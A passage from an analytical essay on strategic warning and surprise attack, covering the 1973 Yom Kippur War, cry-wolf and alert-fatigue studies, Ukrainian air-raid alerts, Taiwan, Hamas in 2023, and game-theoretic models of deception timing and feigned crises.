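The best-known case is the surprise attack by Egypt and Syria on Israel in October 1973. Israel depended heavily on warning because reservists made up about 80% of its army, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, a history of the intelligence failure. Its plans assumed at least two days' notice to call them up. The call-up was therefore Israel's main protective response, but it was expensive and took people out of the economy.

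Before the 1973 war, the Egyptian army held exercises almost every year, and each one made Israelis fear a hidden plan, according to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*. President Anwar Sadat had also said that Egypt would go to war by the end of 1971. When it didn't, Israeli leaders concluded that they did not need to take his threats seriously, as the Israeli colonel Moni Chorev recounts in *Surprise Attack* (1996).

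Israeli military intelligence had a separate reason to expect peace. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not start a war until it could neutralise the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. These beliefs later became known as "the concept". At the end of 1972 the analysts formally estimated that the probability that Egypt would try to cross the Suez Canal in the coming year was close to zero.

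In April 1973 Ashraf Marwan, a well-placed Egyptian spying for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, warned that war would begin in the middle of May. According to the minutes cited in Shalom (2024), the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, told the government on 24 April that an Egyptian attack in May was very unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, disagreed and ordered a partial mobilisation. No attack came, and critics called the mobilisation costly and unnecessary.

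When the Egyptian exercise ended in May, the anti-aircraft missiles, many of the artillery units and much of the bridging equipment stayed in their forward positions. The next build-up would therefore start closer to the canal and give an observer less to notice.

Egypt began another exercise, Tahrir 41, on 1 October, and its newspapers said it would end on the 7th. Units moved up to the sand rampart beside the canal to train and then withdrew, leaving some of their men hidden behind it. Egypt called up reservists, and on 4 October it announced it was sending 20,000 troops home. Very few Egyptian soldiers knew what the exercise was for, and 95% of the prisoners the Israelis later questioned said they had learned of the war only on the morning it began.

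On 3 October Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise and reminded her that his directorate had been right in May. The CIA's Middle East expert also read the activity as exercises like those of the previous two years, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. The attack came at two in the afternoon on 6 October, when 177 Israeli tanks faced 1,400 Syrian ones on the Golan Heights. About ten hours earlier, the Mossad's chief had telephoned home with a firm warning from Marwan.

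#### Which of the three effects was at work

The May alert ended without an attack, which justified only a small cut in the estimated probability of one. Suppose an Israeli minister had been 90% sure that the concept was right, and thought there was a 20% chance of an attack in May if it was wrong. An uneventful May should have raised the minister's confidence in the concept to about 92%. Shalev's reminder probably influenced the meeting much more than that small change justified.

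The October alert also differed from the one in May. Aerial photographs showed 850 Syrian tanks in forward positions, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two in May. On 5 October the Soviet Union began flying the families of its diplomats and advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which it had no reason to do for an exercise. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) reports that an American review that December found the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive. An analyst could have stopped treating the alerts as exchangeable on this evidence, without any theory about Egyptian deception.

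There are clear signs that cost mattered. Israel kept taking cheap steps but did not mobilise the reserves until the morning of the attack. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan sent tanks to the Golan in late September, and on 5 October Elazar cancelled leave and put the regular forces on their highest alert. Chorev cites the historian Uri Bar-Joseph's view that Zeira had become far more concerned with avoiding another expensive alert than with his main duty. Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, fell on 6 October, which made mobilising the reserves even less welcome.

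The case for warning fatigue is weaker than the war's reputation suggests. The estimated probability of attack was already close to zero before the spring alert, so the alert can hardly have lowered it. No attack followed Marwan's spring warning, yet when he sent another in October, the Mossad's chief flew to London to meet him, and the cabinet ordered a large call-up within hours of learning what he had said.

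Other people do seem to have examined the estimate less closely after the May alert. The chief of staff had overruled the analysts that month and turned out to be wrong, and in October senior commanders questioned them much less. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who dealt with Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who received the directorate's reports did not know this. The May alert may therefore have done most of its damage by discrediting the people who had taken it seriously.

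### Planned deception or abandoned attacks

Egyptian accounts present the repeated alerts as deliberate. Ahram Online's *Fifty years on* says Egypt wanted to make Israel go on alert periodically until it grew used to such manoeuvres. But *Strategic deception in the October War*, from the same outlet, is less clear-cut. It dates the preparation of the deception plan from May 1971, yet says that Sadat's threats of war in 1971 and 1972 were mainly a response to discontent at home.

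Chorev writes that the May crisis was not part of Sadat's plan, and he attributes the surprise mostly to Israeli self-deception. Marwan's warning, which named a month and mentioned aircraft arriving from Algeria and Libya, would also fit an attack that Egypt considered and then put off. Governments have a motive to claim after a success that they planned all of it. The autumn exercise was certainly a cover for the attack, but the spring alert probably wasn't staged, even though Egypt benefited from it.

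Whether the opponent was bluffing or abandoned a real attack matters less to the size of the cut than one might expect, because in both cases the opponent chose which alert would be the last. If anything, an abandoned attack should worry the defender more, since it shows that the opponent was willing to fight.

An opponent who gains only from an unanswered attack will call it off if the defender responds to the alert. The alert then ends quietly whether or not the opponent meant to attack, so the quiet ending has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not justify lowering the assumed probability of attack. Nobody could tell from the quiet ending in May 1973 alone whether the warning had been false or the mobilisation had deterred an attack. Logging such an episode as a false alarm is an error, and a rule that is updated from the log will become less responsive because its responses have succeeded.

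Telling a bluff from preparation for a real attack helps a defender judge the next alert. Troops who are only bluffing don't need field hospitals, full stocks of ammunition or bridges left beside a canal. An alert that leaves equipment closer to the border shortens the preparation for a real attack, which is a reason to raise the assumed rate of attack even though no attack followed.

### Cry-wolf experiments and weather warnings

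The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in laboratory experiments, which he described in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. Bodily signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. This is good evidence that cancelling a threat weakens the response to the next one, but it doesn't show that fatigue is the cause, because volunteers who have seen one threat cancelled have good reason to doubt the next.

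Studies of tornado warnings in the United States disagree about whether false alarms make later warnings less effective. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different rates of false alarms and found that an increase of one standard deviation in the share of false warnings raised expected deaths by between 12% and 29%. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. They found that the share of false warnings in a county did not predict whether residents said they took protective action, and did not correlate with what residents believed that share to be.

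People who don't know how often their warnings are false can't be adjusting rationally to that rate, which makes the deaths in the earlier study harder to explain. The surveys are also limited, because people may not do what they say.

Neither group resembles a trained warning crew, but air traffic controllers come closer. Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied nearly 500 automatic collision alerts, many of them false, at five American control centres. They found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts responded less often or later. However, controllers can check an alert against the radar picture within seconds, which a missile crew often can't do.

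### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) is the largest study of real wartime behaviour. It covers more than 3,000 local alerts between March and September 2022 and uses location data from 17 million mobile devices, about 60% of the connected population. The researchers compared how far devices moved in the ten minutes before each alert and the half hour after. Movement was steady before the alert and rose sharply after it, which suggests that people were reacting to the alert and had not seen the attack coming.

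The reaction was strong from March to June and much weaker from July to September. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested several explanations other than fatigue:

- **People might have gone underground.** Phones also record altitude. Devices moved downwards after alerts in the first two months, but hardly at all by the end, so basements had not replaced running to a shelter elsewhere.
- **People might have sheltered indoors.** Ukrainian officials advised those without a shelter to keep two walls between themselves and the street. But the decline was almost identical among devices at least 100 metres from home and among those already on the move, whose owners could not easily have been following this advice.
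- **People might have learned that the alerts were inaccurate.** The researchers divided alerts according to how often recent alerts in the same area had been false, over the previous 14 days and then over shorter periods. If people were learning about accuracy, the response should have held up better where alerts had been reliable. It fell by a similar amount in both groups.

They then divided the alerts by how long people in the area had spent under alarm in the previous three weeks. In the spring, time under alarm made little difference to the response. Later, the response was weaker where people had spent longer under alarm, as one would expect from fatigue.

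The test of learning is clever, but it doesn't rule out that residents may have had good reason to respond less. Even an accurate alert covers a large area, and the chance that a missile will hit any one building is small. Residents who gradually discovered this would respond less everywhere, whatever the local rate of false alarms. The comparison by time under alarm also can't distinguish fatigue from the growing burden of sheltering, because another hour in a shelter is harder to bear for someone who has already lost a week's work and sleep. The study therefore provides convincing evidence that the response fell by more than local accuracy explains, but less convincing evidence that fatigue was the reason.

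Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that people's response to the alerts prevented 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 45% of those that occurred in the same months. The estimate falls to 1,269, or 35%, if people would have taken some shelter without alerts. These are roughly 31% and 26% of the casualties that would otherwise have occurred. A further 8 to 15% of the observed casualties might have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. These figures assume that the link between movement and casualties in the early months was causal and held later.

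The decline was partly reversible. On days when the government also issued nationwide warnings based on credible intelligence, such as before Independence Day, people responded to alerts about 50% more strongly than to comparable alerts on other days. This is encouraging for people who write warnings, but it fits both readings, because a well-calibrated person would also respond more to a more credible warning.

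#### Economic cost and Russian intent

Sirens also interrupt work. Euromaidan Press' *What does a Russian air raid alarm cost Ukraine's economy?* describes a 2026 study by researchers from Bocconi University and the National Bank of Ukraine. It reports that the rate at which employers and job seekers find each other on Ukraine's largest job site has fallen since the invasion by about 15% nationally and by about 20% in the regions most exposed to the war. The news outlet blames the alarms, but the researchers it quotes also mention fear, uncertainty, damaged infrastructure and blackouts. The 20% is best read as the combined effect of living near the war, and the sirens' share of it is unknown.

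None of this evidence shows what Russia intended, because fatigue would develop in the same way if every alert came from a real attack, and in Ukraine a great many did. The most suggestive evidence of staging concerns the MiG-31K, a Russian jet that can carry the Kinzhal ballistic missile. When one takes off, sirens sound across most of Ukraine, and many of these flights end without a launch. Ukrainian officials have accused Russia of using such flights to exhaust people. But training and patrol flights would produce the same pattern, so establishing intent would require evidence of the orders behind the flights.

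### Chinese exercises around Taiwan

China's exercises around Taiwan pose the problem that Israel faced in 1973, although in this case an attack may never come. In 2025 China held two large named exercises there, Strait Thunder in April and Justice Mission at the end of December, in addition to almost daily flights near the island. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in February 2025 that such manoeuvres were rehearsals for forcing Taiwan into unification. He added that an exercise would soon be able to hide the signs of an actual attack.

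His concern is about the likelihood ratio at least as much as the assumed attack rate, because frequent exercises make the same activity more common when no attack is coming. Suppose a deployment always precedes an attack and used to occur in one quiet month out of 100, giving a likelihood ratio of 100. If it now occurs in one quiet month out of four, the ratio is 4. Refusing to lower the assumed attack rate does not restore the deployment's lost value as evidence.

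A defender can look for preparations that an exercise doesn't need, such as stockpiling blood or requisitioning civilian ferries, although a thorough rehearsal may include some of these. Taiwan has introduced drills in which its units practise moving to combat readiness at short notice. These drills make the response faster and perhaps cheaper, so less depends on judging each exercise correctly.

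The exercises have other plausible purposes, including training, punishing Taiwan's government for particular speeches and showing resolve to the public at home. As with Egypt's spring alert, they could weaken the warning whether or not anyone in Beijing planned this.

### Why Washington still predicted the invasion of Ukraine

The United States warned of Russia's invasion of Ukraine even though Russia's earlier behaviour seems likely to produce a cry-wolf effect. In the spring of 2021 Russia massed around 100,000 troops near the border. On 22 April its defence minister announced that they had completed an exercise and would return to base, but some of their heavy equipment stayed near Voronezh, much as Egypt's had stayed near the canal. Russian forces built up again in the autumn, and Russia again denied any plan to attack. The United States was warning its allies by November and said publicly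 in February 2022 that President Putin had decided to invade, which he did on 24 February.

One reason is that a single uneventful alert justifies only a small cut in the assumed attack rate, and good evidence easily outweighs even a long series of them. The rule described earlier divides the rate by about four after 13 quiet alerts. One independent report that is four times as probable if an attack is coming as it would be otherwise restores the original rate. American officials had intelligence about Russian war plans as well as satellite pictures of troops, and the second build-up differed visibly from the first. It included forces in Belarus, on the shortest route to Kyiv, and later supplies of blood for the wounded.

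Washington also had less reason to hold back a warning, because it had no reserves to mobilise and risked mainly embarrassment. Ukraine's position was closer to Israel's. Its government played down the danger in public, and President Volodymyr Zelensky later told the *Washington Post* that warning the population from the autumn onwards would have cost the country $7 billion a month.

France had seen the same spring build-up and withdrawal as the United States, and much of the same evidence in the winter, but its intelligence services did not expect a full invasion. The chief of the French defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, later said they had thought Russia would lose far too much by conquering Ukraine. The Israeli concept of 1973 rested on similar reasoning. In both cases the analysts had a theory of why the opponent would not fight, and it would have kept their estimate low even without earlier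 alerts.

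## Recognising attacks timed for periods of low suspicion

An opponent who wants the defender to expect no attack can wait for a quiet period rather than stage anything. During such a period, the defender's rule requires the most evidence before acting.

With the example detector, the defender answers 60% of attacks on the calm setting and 99% on the crisis setting, where it also acts on weak alarms. Suppose that 90% of past attacks came in crises. The defender would then have answered, on average,

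$$0.9\times 0.99+0.1\times 0.60\approx 95\%$$

The table also shows what an attack is worth to the attacker from the earlier sections, who gains 3 if the attack goes unanswered and loses 1 if it is answered.

| Timing of the attack | Share of attacks answered | Average value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 99% | −0.96 |
| Calm | 60% | +0.60 |
| Past mixture | 95% | −0.80 |

The average was accurate for past attacks, but those attackers may have had little choice about when to attack, or may have faced a different rule. An opponent who knows this rule and can choose the timing will attack in a calm period, when the figure is 60%. A designer who judged the system by its average would wrongly conclude that attacking it is never worthwhile.

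Correcting the calm rate is of limited help. In the example, the attack rate per window is 1 in 100,000 in calm periods and 1 in 100 in crises, so 90% of attacks fall in crises if crises take up about 0.9% of all windows, or roughly three days a year. If the number of attacks stays the same but every attacker moves to a calm period, the calm rate rises only tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, because there are so many calm windows. A weak alarm then gives a posterior probability of attack of about 4%, so even a defender who knew the attackers had moved would be right to ignore weak alarms at a 50% threshold.

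The defender has to guard about 36,000 calm windows a year, and the attacker needs only one of them. A minimum value for the assumed rate (see "Choosing a rule that holds when the opponent knows it") therefore can't solve the problem unless some responses cause little loss when they are needless. At 4%, a step is worth taking on every weak alarm if the loss from taking it needlessly is less than about a 26th of the loss it prevents when taken in time.

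### Saving a means of surprise for high stakes

An opponent may also hold back the means of achieving surprise. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asks when a government should use a double agent, a broken code or a new weapon, given that using such a resource risks revealing it. In his model, the best policy is to keep the resource until the stakes reach a certain threshold, then use it.

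He illustrates this with a die. His figures fit a game in which a player loses the number of dollars shown on each roll, but can choose one roll on which to win twice that number instead. A player who chooses the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, but waiting for a six leads to an average loss of $3, because the player loses too much on the rolls before it comes up.

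Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to secret ways of breaking into computers. They describe a resource by its persistence $P$, the probability that it will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it, and its stealth $S$, the same probability if the owner does. The owner uses it whenever the stakes reach a threshold $T$, which happens with probability $q$ each year and brings an average gain of $G$. If a gain next year is worth $w$ times the same gain now, the value of the resource is

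$$V=\frac{qG}{1-wP+qw(P-S)}$$

Waiting to use a resource is worthwhile when its persistence is high, its stealth is low and a few rare events matter far more than ordinary ones. One example is a resource that keeps indefinitely but works only once ($P=1$, $S=0$), with $w=0.9$. If the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the owner does best to use it when they are 5 or 6. If they are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, which is closer to international politics, the owner should wait for 32.

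If somebody will probably discover a resource anyway, its holder should use it early, even at low stakes. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws, so its makers had reason to hurry, although the stakes were also high.

A good record of predicting an opponent in minor disputes is weak evidence about a major one. Suppose a defender has correctly predicted an opponent's moves in 40 minor disputes. An opponent with no hidden resource would have behaved predictably in all 40, and so would one that was saving its resource for something bigger. The record is equally likely in either case (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it doesn't help the defender judge whether the opponent has such a resource. Axelrod warns that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes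 become large.

His model is somewhat at odds with the timing example. High stakes often come with a crisis, when the defender is already suspicious, whereas the attacker in the example prefers calm. The two attackers exploit different parts of the calculation. One that waits for calm benefits from the low assumed attack rate, while one that has secretly learned to blind a satellite, and saves that ability for a crisis, makes the likelihood ratios wrong just when the defender relies on them most.

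Axelrod also assumes that the stakes don't depend on whether the player uses the resource. That is reasonable for a resource saved for a crisis that someone else starts, but a government that starts a war sets the stakes itself, and it can do so on a day that looks ordinary to the defender. He also notes that if a resource loses value over time, an owner who expects a long peace may as well use it for a smaller purpose, which is another reason a surprise could come in peacetime.

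### Behaving well in order to be believed

An opponent can also build up trust before exploiting it. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. A person becomes credible by consistently providing accurate information or useful service, and in some situations can then gain by exploiting that reputation. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, put the result in political terms: an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to have more opportunities later.

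Suppose a defender thinks there is an 80% chance that a neighbour is peaceful, a 15% chance that it is an impatient enemy who breaks half of its small agreements, and a 5% chance that it is a patient enemy who keeps them all until the day it attacks. The neighbour then keeps ten agreements in a row. The probability that it is peaceful rises to 94%, and the probability that it is an impatient enemy falls almost to zero. But the probability that it is a patient enemy also rises slightly, to 5.9%. The defender should therefore trust the neighbour more in general, but is no safer from a planned surprise attack.

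*Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) describes a game in which one player may have hidden aims that conflict with the other's, and behaves well while enough is still at stake in later rounds. If the possible conflict is large, the arrangement that suits both players best starts with small stakes and increases them. For treaties, Axelrod instead suggests making the stages of a withdrawal or an arms reduction roughly equal in importance, so that there is never an especially good moment to cheat. A warning system can't use either remedy against a missile attack, because it doesn't control the stakes.

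A deceiver who can cheat more than once can alternate between honesty and deception. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) describes a policy in which a sender of information is honest until trust reaches an upper level, deceives until trust falls below a lower one, and then rebuilds it. Between the two levels the sender continues what it was doing, so it may be either honest or deceptive at the same level of trust. This policy could fit border incidents or electronic interference, but not a large nuclear attack, which would use up the trust all at once.

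### The Hamas attack of October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the barrier around the territory, attacked Israeli communities and military positions, and took hostages. In *Early Warning Revisited*, Shapira (2025), a retired colonel in Israeli military intelligence, draws on press reports and the investigations the Israeli military published in February 2025. He treats much of the evidence as preliminary.

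In his account, Israel's political leaders, commanders and intelligence agencies all believed Hamas did not dare start a war. They thought Hamas had learned from the fighting of May 2021 how much a war would hurt it, and that the barrier had made raids futile. Israel also let Qatari money into Gaza and admitted thousands of Gazan labourers because it thought Hamas also wanted quiet.

Hamas's acceptance of money and work permits was poor evidence that it was deterred, because it would also have accepted them while preparing to attack. It is less clear how far Hamas was pretending to be deterred. It hid some of its preparations and, Shapira writes, may have spread disinformation, but in the years before the attack its senior officials repeatedly said that they intended to carry one out.

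Israeli doctrine had meanwhile come close to assuming, as in the timing example, that attacks come in crises. In the years before 2023, officers increasingly expected wars to grow out of unintended escalation, as they believed the Gaza war of 2014 had done. This implied that a period without escalation was safe. During 2023 the intelligence agencies told political leaders that Israeli deterrence was weakening, but the head of research in military intelligence expected any attack to come from the north, from Hizballah and the forces allied with Iran. The warning of a higher risk was not applied specifically to Gaza.

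Israel had also seen signs of an attack that were not followed by one. In 2022 it obtained a Hamas invasion plan known as "Jericho Wall", which intelligence officials called imaginary because they thought Hamas could not carry it out. Hamas units also practised crossing the border in large numbers, openly and sometimes on television. The historian Azar Gat writes in *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, that military intelligence thought these exercises were mainly meant to keep the units ready and motivated. As with the refugee reports from Cuba, officials seem to have counted a low prior twice, using it both to judge an attack unlikely and to dismiss the plan for one.

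The agencies also rated their own ability to warn of a planned Hamas attack as high, and this affected what they could infer from silence. Hearing nothing divides the odds of an attack by 100 if an agency would notice 99% of planned attacks, but only by two if it would notice half. Gat notes that Israeli intelligence had no informer among the thousands of fighters who spent that night preparing.

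Signs and reports of unusual activity reached Israel during the night of 6–7 October. Shapira writes that the belief in Hamas's restraint began to unravel in those hours, yet commanders did not even put the forces near Gaza on the standard alert at dawn. Such an alert does very little harm if no attack comes. If a needless dawn alert does a hundredth of the harm that a timely one prevents, it is worth ordering whenever the probability of an attack is above about 1%. An alert could therefore be justified even if the commanders thought an attack unlikely. Either they put the probability below roughly that threshold, or they demanded far more certainty than the alert required. Only a record of the probabilities they assigned that night could show which explanation is correct.

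### Whether surprise always succeeds

Gat's article for INSS lists 13 wars that began with a surprise attack, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. He says these were the only attempts at strategic surprise in the twentieth century, by which he means surprise at the very start of a war, and that all of them succeeded.

Gat answers two objections to how he selected the cases. The first is that failed attempts might be missing from the record, and he replies that historians know the wars of the century too well for that. The second is that an attacker who finds the defender prepared can postpone, so that only the promising attempts take place. He accepts that this happens but still finds it astonishing that every attempt that went ahead succeeded.

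The second reply weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. Suppose governments planned 30 surprise attacks, defenders noticed 17 of them and mobilised, and the planners called off all 17. A list of wars would show 13 successes in 13 attempts, although the defenders had detected more than half of the plans. Gat's record is therefore better evidence that attackers can tell when a defender is unprepared than that defenders can't detect an attack. That ability is still a problem for anyone designing an adjustment rule, because the attacker in the timing example needs it. Even if the 13 cases were a random sample of attempts, 13 successes in a row would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 80%.

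The list also depends on what counts as an attempt. On 3 December 1971 Pakistan's air force struck Indian airfields, hoping to destroy aircraft on the ground as Israel had done in 1967. India expected a strike and had protected its aircraft, and the damage was slight. Gat doesn't list this attack. He could reply that Indian and Pakistani troops were already fighting in East Pakistan, but then the perfect score depends on a judgement about when the war began.

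"Success" also covers several kinds of failure by the defender. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) cites research which found that American intelligence had clearly warned of the Korean War, one of Gat's 13 cases, but that leaders pursuing other policies largely failed to recognise the warning. Surprise is also a matter of degree. Gat himself credits the tanks that Israel sent to the Golan Heights just before the 1973 war with saving the front.

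### What limits the attacker's choice of moment

Very few of these attacks came during a period of calm. Gat writes that in almost all of his cases the victim could see the attacker's forces gathering, and many of the wars followed an open quarrel. American satellites showed Iraq massing its troops in 1990, but the American and Kuwaiti governments thought Saddam Hussein was only putting pressure on Kuwait over a disputed oil field. In 1941 Stalin interpreted the German build-up partly as similar pressure and partly as a defence against a Soviet attack.

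In such cases the defender could see plenty, but suspicion was low because of what it believed about the opponent's motives. An adjustment rule that raised the assumed rate whenever a serious dispute coincided with a military build-up would have been on its crisis setting before most of the attacks on Gat's list. It would also have been on that setting during many disputes that did not lead to war, since, as Gat acknowledges, those who take a build-up for mere pressure are often right. The rule would have done less well in October 2023, because a lightly armed force can attack without massing tanks.

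Attackers also face constraints on when they can strike. An army may need months to assemble, a landing needs a calm sea, and a government needs a reason to fight that its generals and allies will accept. These constraints may rule out the quietest periods or create the tension the attacker wants to avoid. If they force half of all attackers to strike during a crisis while the other half choose a calm period, the defender answers about 80% of attacks under the example rule, compared with 95% in the past and 60% if all attackers could choose their timing freely.

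Missiles that are always ready to launch need no build-up and hardly depend on the weather, so a nuclear attacker can choose when to strike more freely than an army can. Its main constraint is the fear of retaliation, so the timing problem is most serious where, as in the police game, an attack benefits the attacker only if the defender fails to respond.

### Waiting for unambiguous warning

American planners often distinguish *ambiguous warning*, such as troop movements that might or might not lead to war, from *unambiguous warning*, which they expect in the last days before an attack. Copple argues that plans should not depend on unambiguous warning. She recalls a meeting at which officers debated for more than 90 minutes what an unambiguous sign of war would be, and ended further from agreement than when they began.

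In the example detector, only a strong alarm is nearly unambiguous. A defender who responds only to strong alarms will respond to 60% of attacks in every period, including a crisis, so the opponent doesn't need to wait for calm.

A signal that looks clear in hindsight may also have had an innocent explanation at the time. At 7:02 on the morning of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American radar operators on Oahu detected a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer on duty told them to disregard it because he thought the aircraft were American bombers due from the mainland. The navy had issued a war warning ten days earlier, but its analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya.

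Copple and Gat draw different lessons from the American prediction of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the one clear success they both discuss. Copple presents it as a case where each stage of the warning process worked, beginning three months before the invasion and ending with field hospitals near the border. Gat suspects that the United States had a senior source in Moscow, because it announced a date that was only two days early. If he is right, the case shows the value of rare inside information, and a defender without such a source shouldn't expect to do as well.

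Copple's remedy is to base plans on ambiguous warning, judged by the opponent's military posture and readiness to start a war. Her two main cases are attacks that took place, so they can't show how often similar signs appeared and no attack followed. How disruptive the remedy would be depends on that number. The example detector gives about 36 false weak alarms in a year of calm. A defender could easily check a second sensor or wake a few more people 36 times a year, but it probably couldn't send its bombers into the air each time.

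## Recognising a crisis feigned to make a defender oversensitive

An opponent can also raise the assumed attack rate. A *feigned crisis* is threatening behaviour meant to do this, such as an ultimatum, warships in unusual places or a conspicuous bomber alert. The opponent wants the defender to use the crisis setting, and need not intend to attack.

On that setting, the defender with the example detector acts on weak alarms as well as strong ones. When there is no attack, one window in 1,000 produces a weak alarm, and ten days contain 1,000 windows. Over a ten-day crisis the defender should therefore expect one false weak alarm, and the chance of at least one is

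$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

The chance of a false strong alarm in the same ten days is about 0.1%. The opponent has raised the chance of a needless response from that level to nearly two in three by feigning a crisis, without altering the detector.

| Length of feigned crisis | False weak alarms expected | Chance of at least one | Chance of a false strong alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01% |
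| 10 days | 1 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 13 days | 1.3 | 73% | 0.13% |
| 30 days | 3 | 95% | 0.3% |

The last two rows match the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Its most tense period lasted 13 days, and American forces stayed on raised alert for 30 days.

The defender's arithmetic is correct, but the opponent has falsified one of the inputs. If the true attack rate has stayed at its calm level, the probability of attack after a weak alarm is still 0.39%, whatever the defender calculates.

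Feigning a crisis also has a drawback for the opponent, because a defender on the crisis setting answers 99% of attacks instead of 60%. It is therefore a poor way to prepare a surprise attack, unless the opponent repeats it until it works like a series of staged alerts.

### Why anyone would want a nuclear-armed defender on edge

The most familiar motive is coercion. In his chapter on threats that leave something to chance in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) points out that a government can enter a situation that will probably, but not certainly, end without a general war. The remaining risk puts pressure on the other side to give way. A defender who might react to a false alarm increases both the risk and the pressure. But the coercer runs the same risk, and can't remove it without weakening the threat.

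An opponent with other motives doesn't need to frighten the defender as much. Raised readiness wears out aircraft and crews, so an opponent may hope to make the defender spend more on reacting than it spends itself on staging the crisis. It may also want to learn which forces move first and how long they take. Or it may want the defender to respond to several false alarms, so that leaders and allies stop trusting the warnings. In that case, the feigned crisis lowers the response to a real attack.

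A third party that wants two other countries to fight has the most dangerous incentives, because it may escape the consequences of their war. The other manipulators need to frighten the defender into reacting without provoking a launch, and they can't observe how close it is to launching.

### Whether each side's fear of the other multiplies the danger

The economist Thomas Schelling examined a related worry in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether a small initial chance of attack grows through a "multiplier" as each side fears what the other fears. He imagined a householder with a gun meeting an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

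In the first version of his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a probability $P$ of attacking when it shouldn't, for example by mistake, and both sides know these probabilities. A side that otherwise expects restraint does better by attacking first if

$$0.5(1-P)>(1-P)-0.5P,\qquad\text{that is, if }P>50\%$$

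where $P$ is the other side's probability of attacking.

If both probabilities are below 50%, neither side has a reason to strike first, and each can work out that the other has none either, so their fears don't escalate. If either probability is above 50%, both sides attack for certain. This version has no multiplier, because fear either adds nothing to the original risk or makes war inevitable.

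For someone feigning a crisis, such an abrupt change is worse than a gradual one. Raising the defender's estimate of $P$ from 20% to 45% might win a concession, but raising it to 55% would bring an attack. Schelling assumes that both sides know the true probabilities, whereas a manipulator knows that it is bluffing and the defender doesn't. That knowledge gives the manipulator little protection, because once the defender has decided to strike, the manipulator's best response is to strike too. A simultaneous attack is worth 0 to the manipulator, and being surprised is worth −0.5.

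The 50% is an action threshold for a pre-emptive attack, and the formula $C/(C+S)$ from the first section gives the same answer. A mistaken attack loses the defender 0.5, the difference between peace and a successful surprise. Waiting in error also loses 0.5. If most of the defender's forces would survive, so that being surprised is worth −0.1 instead of −0.5, the threshold rises to 83% and the defender is harder to frighten into war.

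#### When a multiplier does appear

When Schelling added imperfect warning systems to his model, he found a multiplier effect in which each side's fear of attack can increase the other's. Each side decides how much evidence its system needs to raise an alarm. Requiring less evidence catches more real attacks but produces more false alarms, and in his model a false alarm leads to an attack. A side that becomes more afraid may therefore require less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives the other side a reason to do the same.

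A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose that for every percentage point added to one side's chance of attacking, the defender adds $a$ points to its own chance and the opponent adds $b$. If a feigned crisis initially adds one point to the defender's chance, the total increase is

$$\frac{1}{1-ab}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the defender's chance of attacking by mistake rises by 1.3 points and the opponent's by 0.7. If both are 0.9, the increases are 5.3 and 4.7 points. If the product $ab$ reaches 1, the process has no stable end point. Schelling's equations use curves instead of fixed numbers, but the condition for stability is the same.

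An adjustment rule that accepts weaker evidence in a crisis behaves like the defender in this version of the model. The resulting danger falls partly on the manipulator, the likely target of the defender's mistaken attack. The manipulator may also start to misread signals itself, because it now has a reason to fear such an attack.

The multiplier isn't inevitable. Schelling notes that a frightened side might tighten its criteria if the enemy's greater alertness also made the enemy harder to surprise. His model also allows only one response, attack. A defender who instead disperses bombers after a false alarm has harmed nobody, although the opponent may take the dispersal for preparation to attack. The multiplier is probably weaker when the defender has such protective options, to a degree that depends on how well the opponent can tell them from offensive steps.

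Schelling also found that both sides would gain if they made their warning systems less sensitive together. If they are equally likely to launch a deliberate surprise attack, must have identical systems, and value a successful surprise less than peace, both would do best with no warning system at all. But they would struggle to enforce such an agreement, because an inspector who examines a radar can't see how much evidence its owner will demand in a future emergency.

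### Accidents, mischief and the problem of standing down

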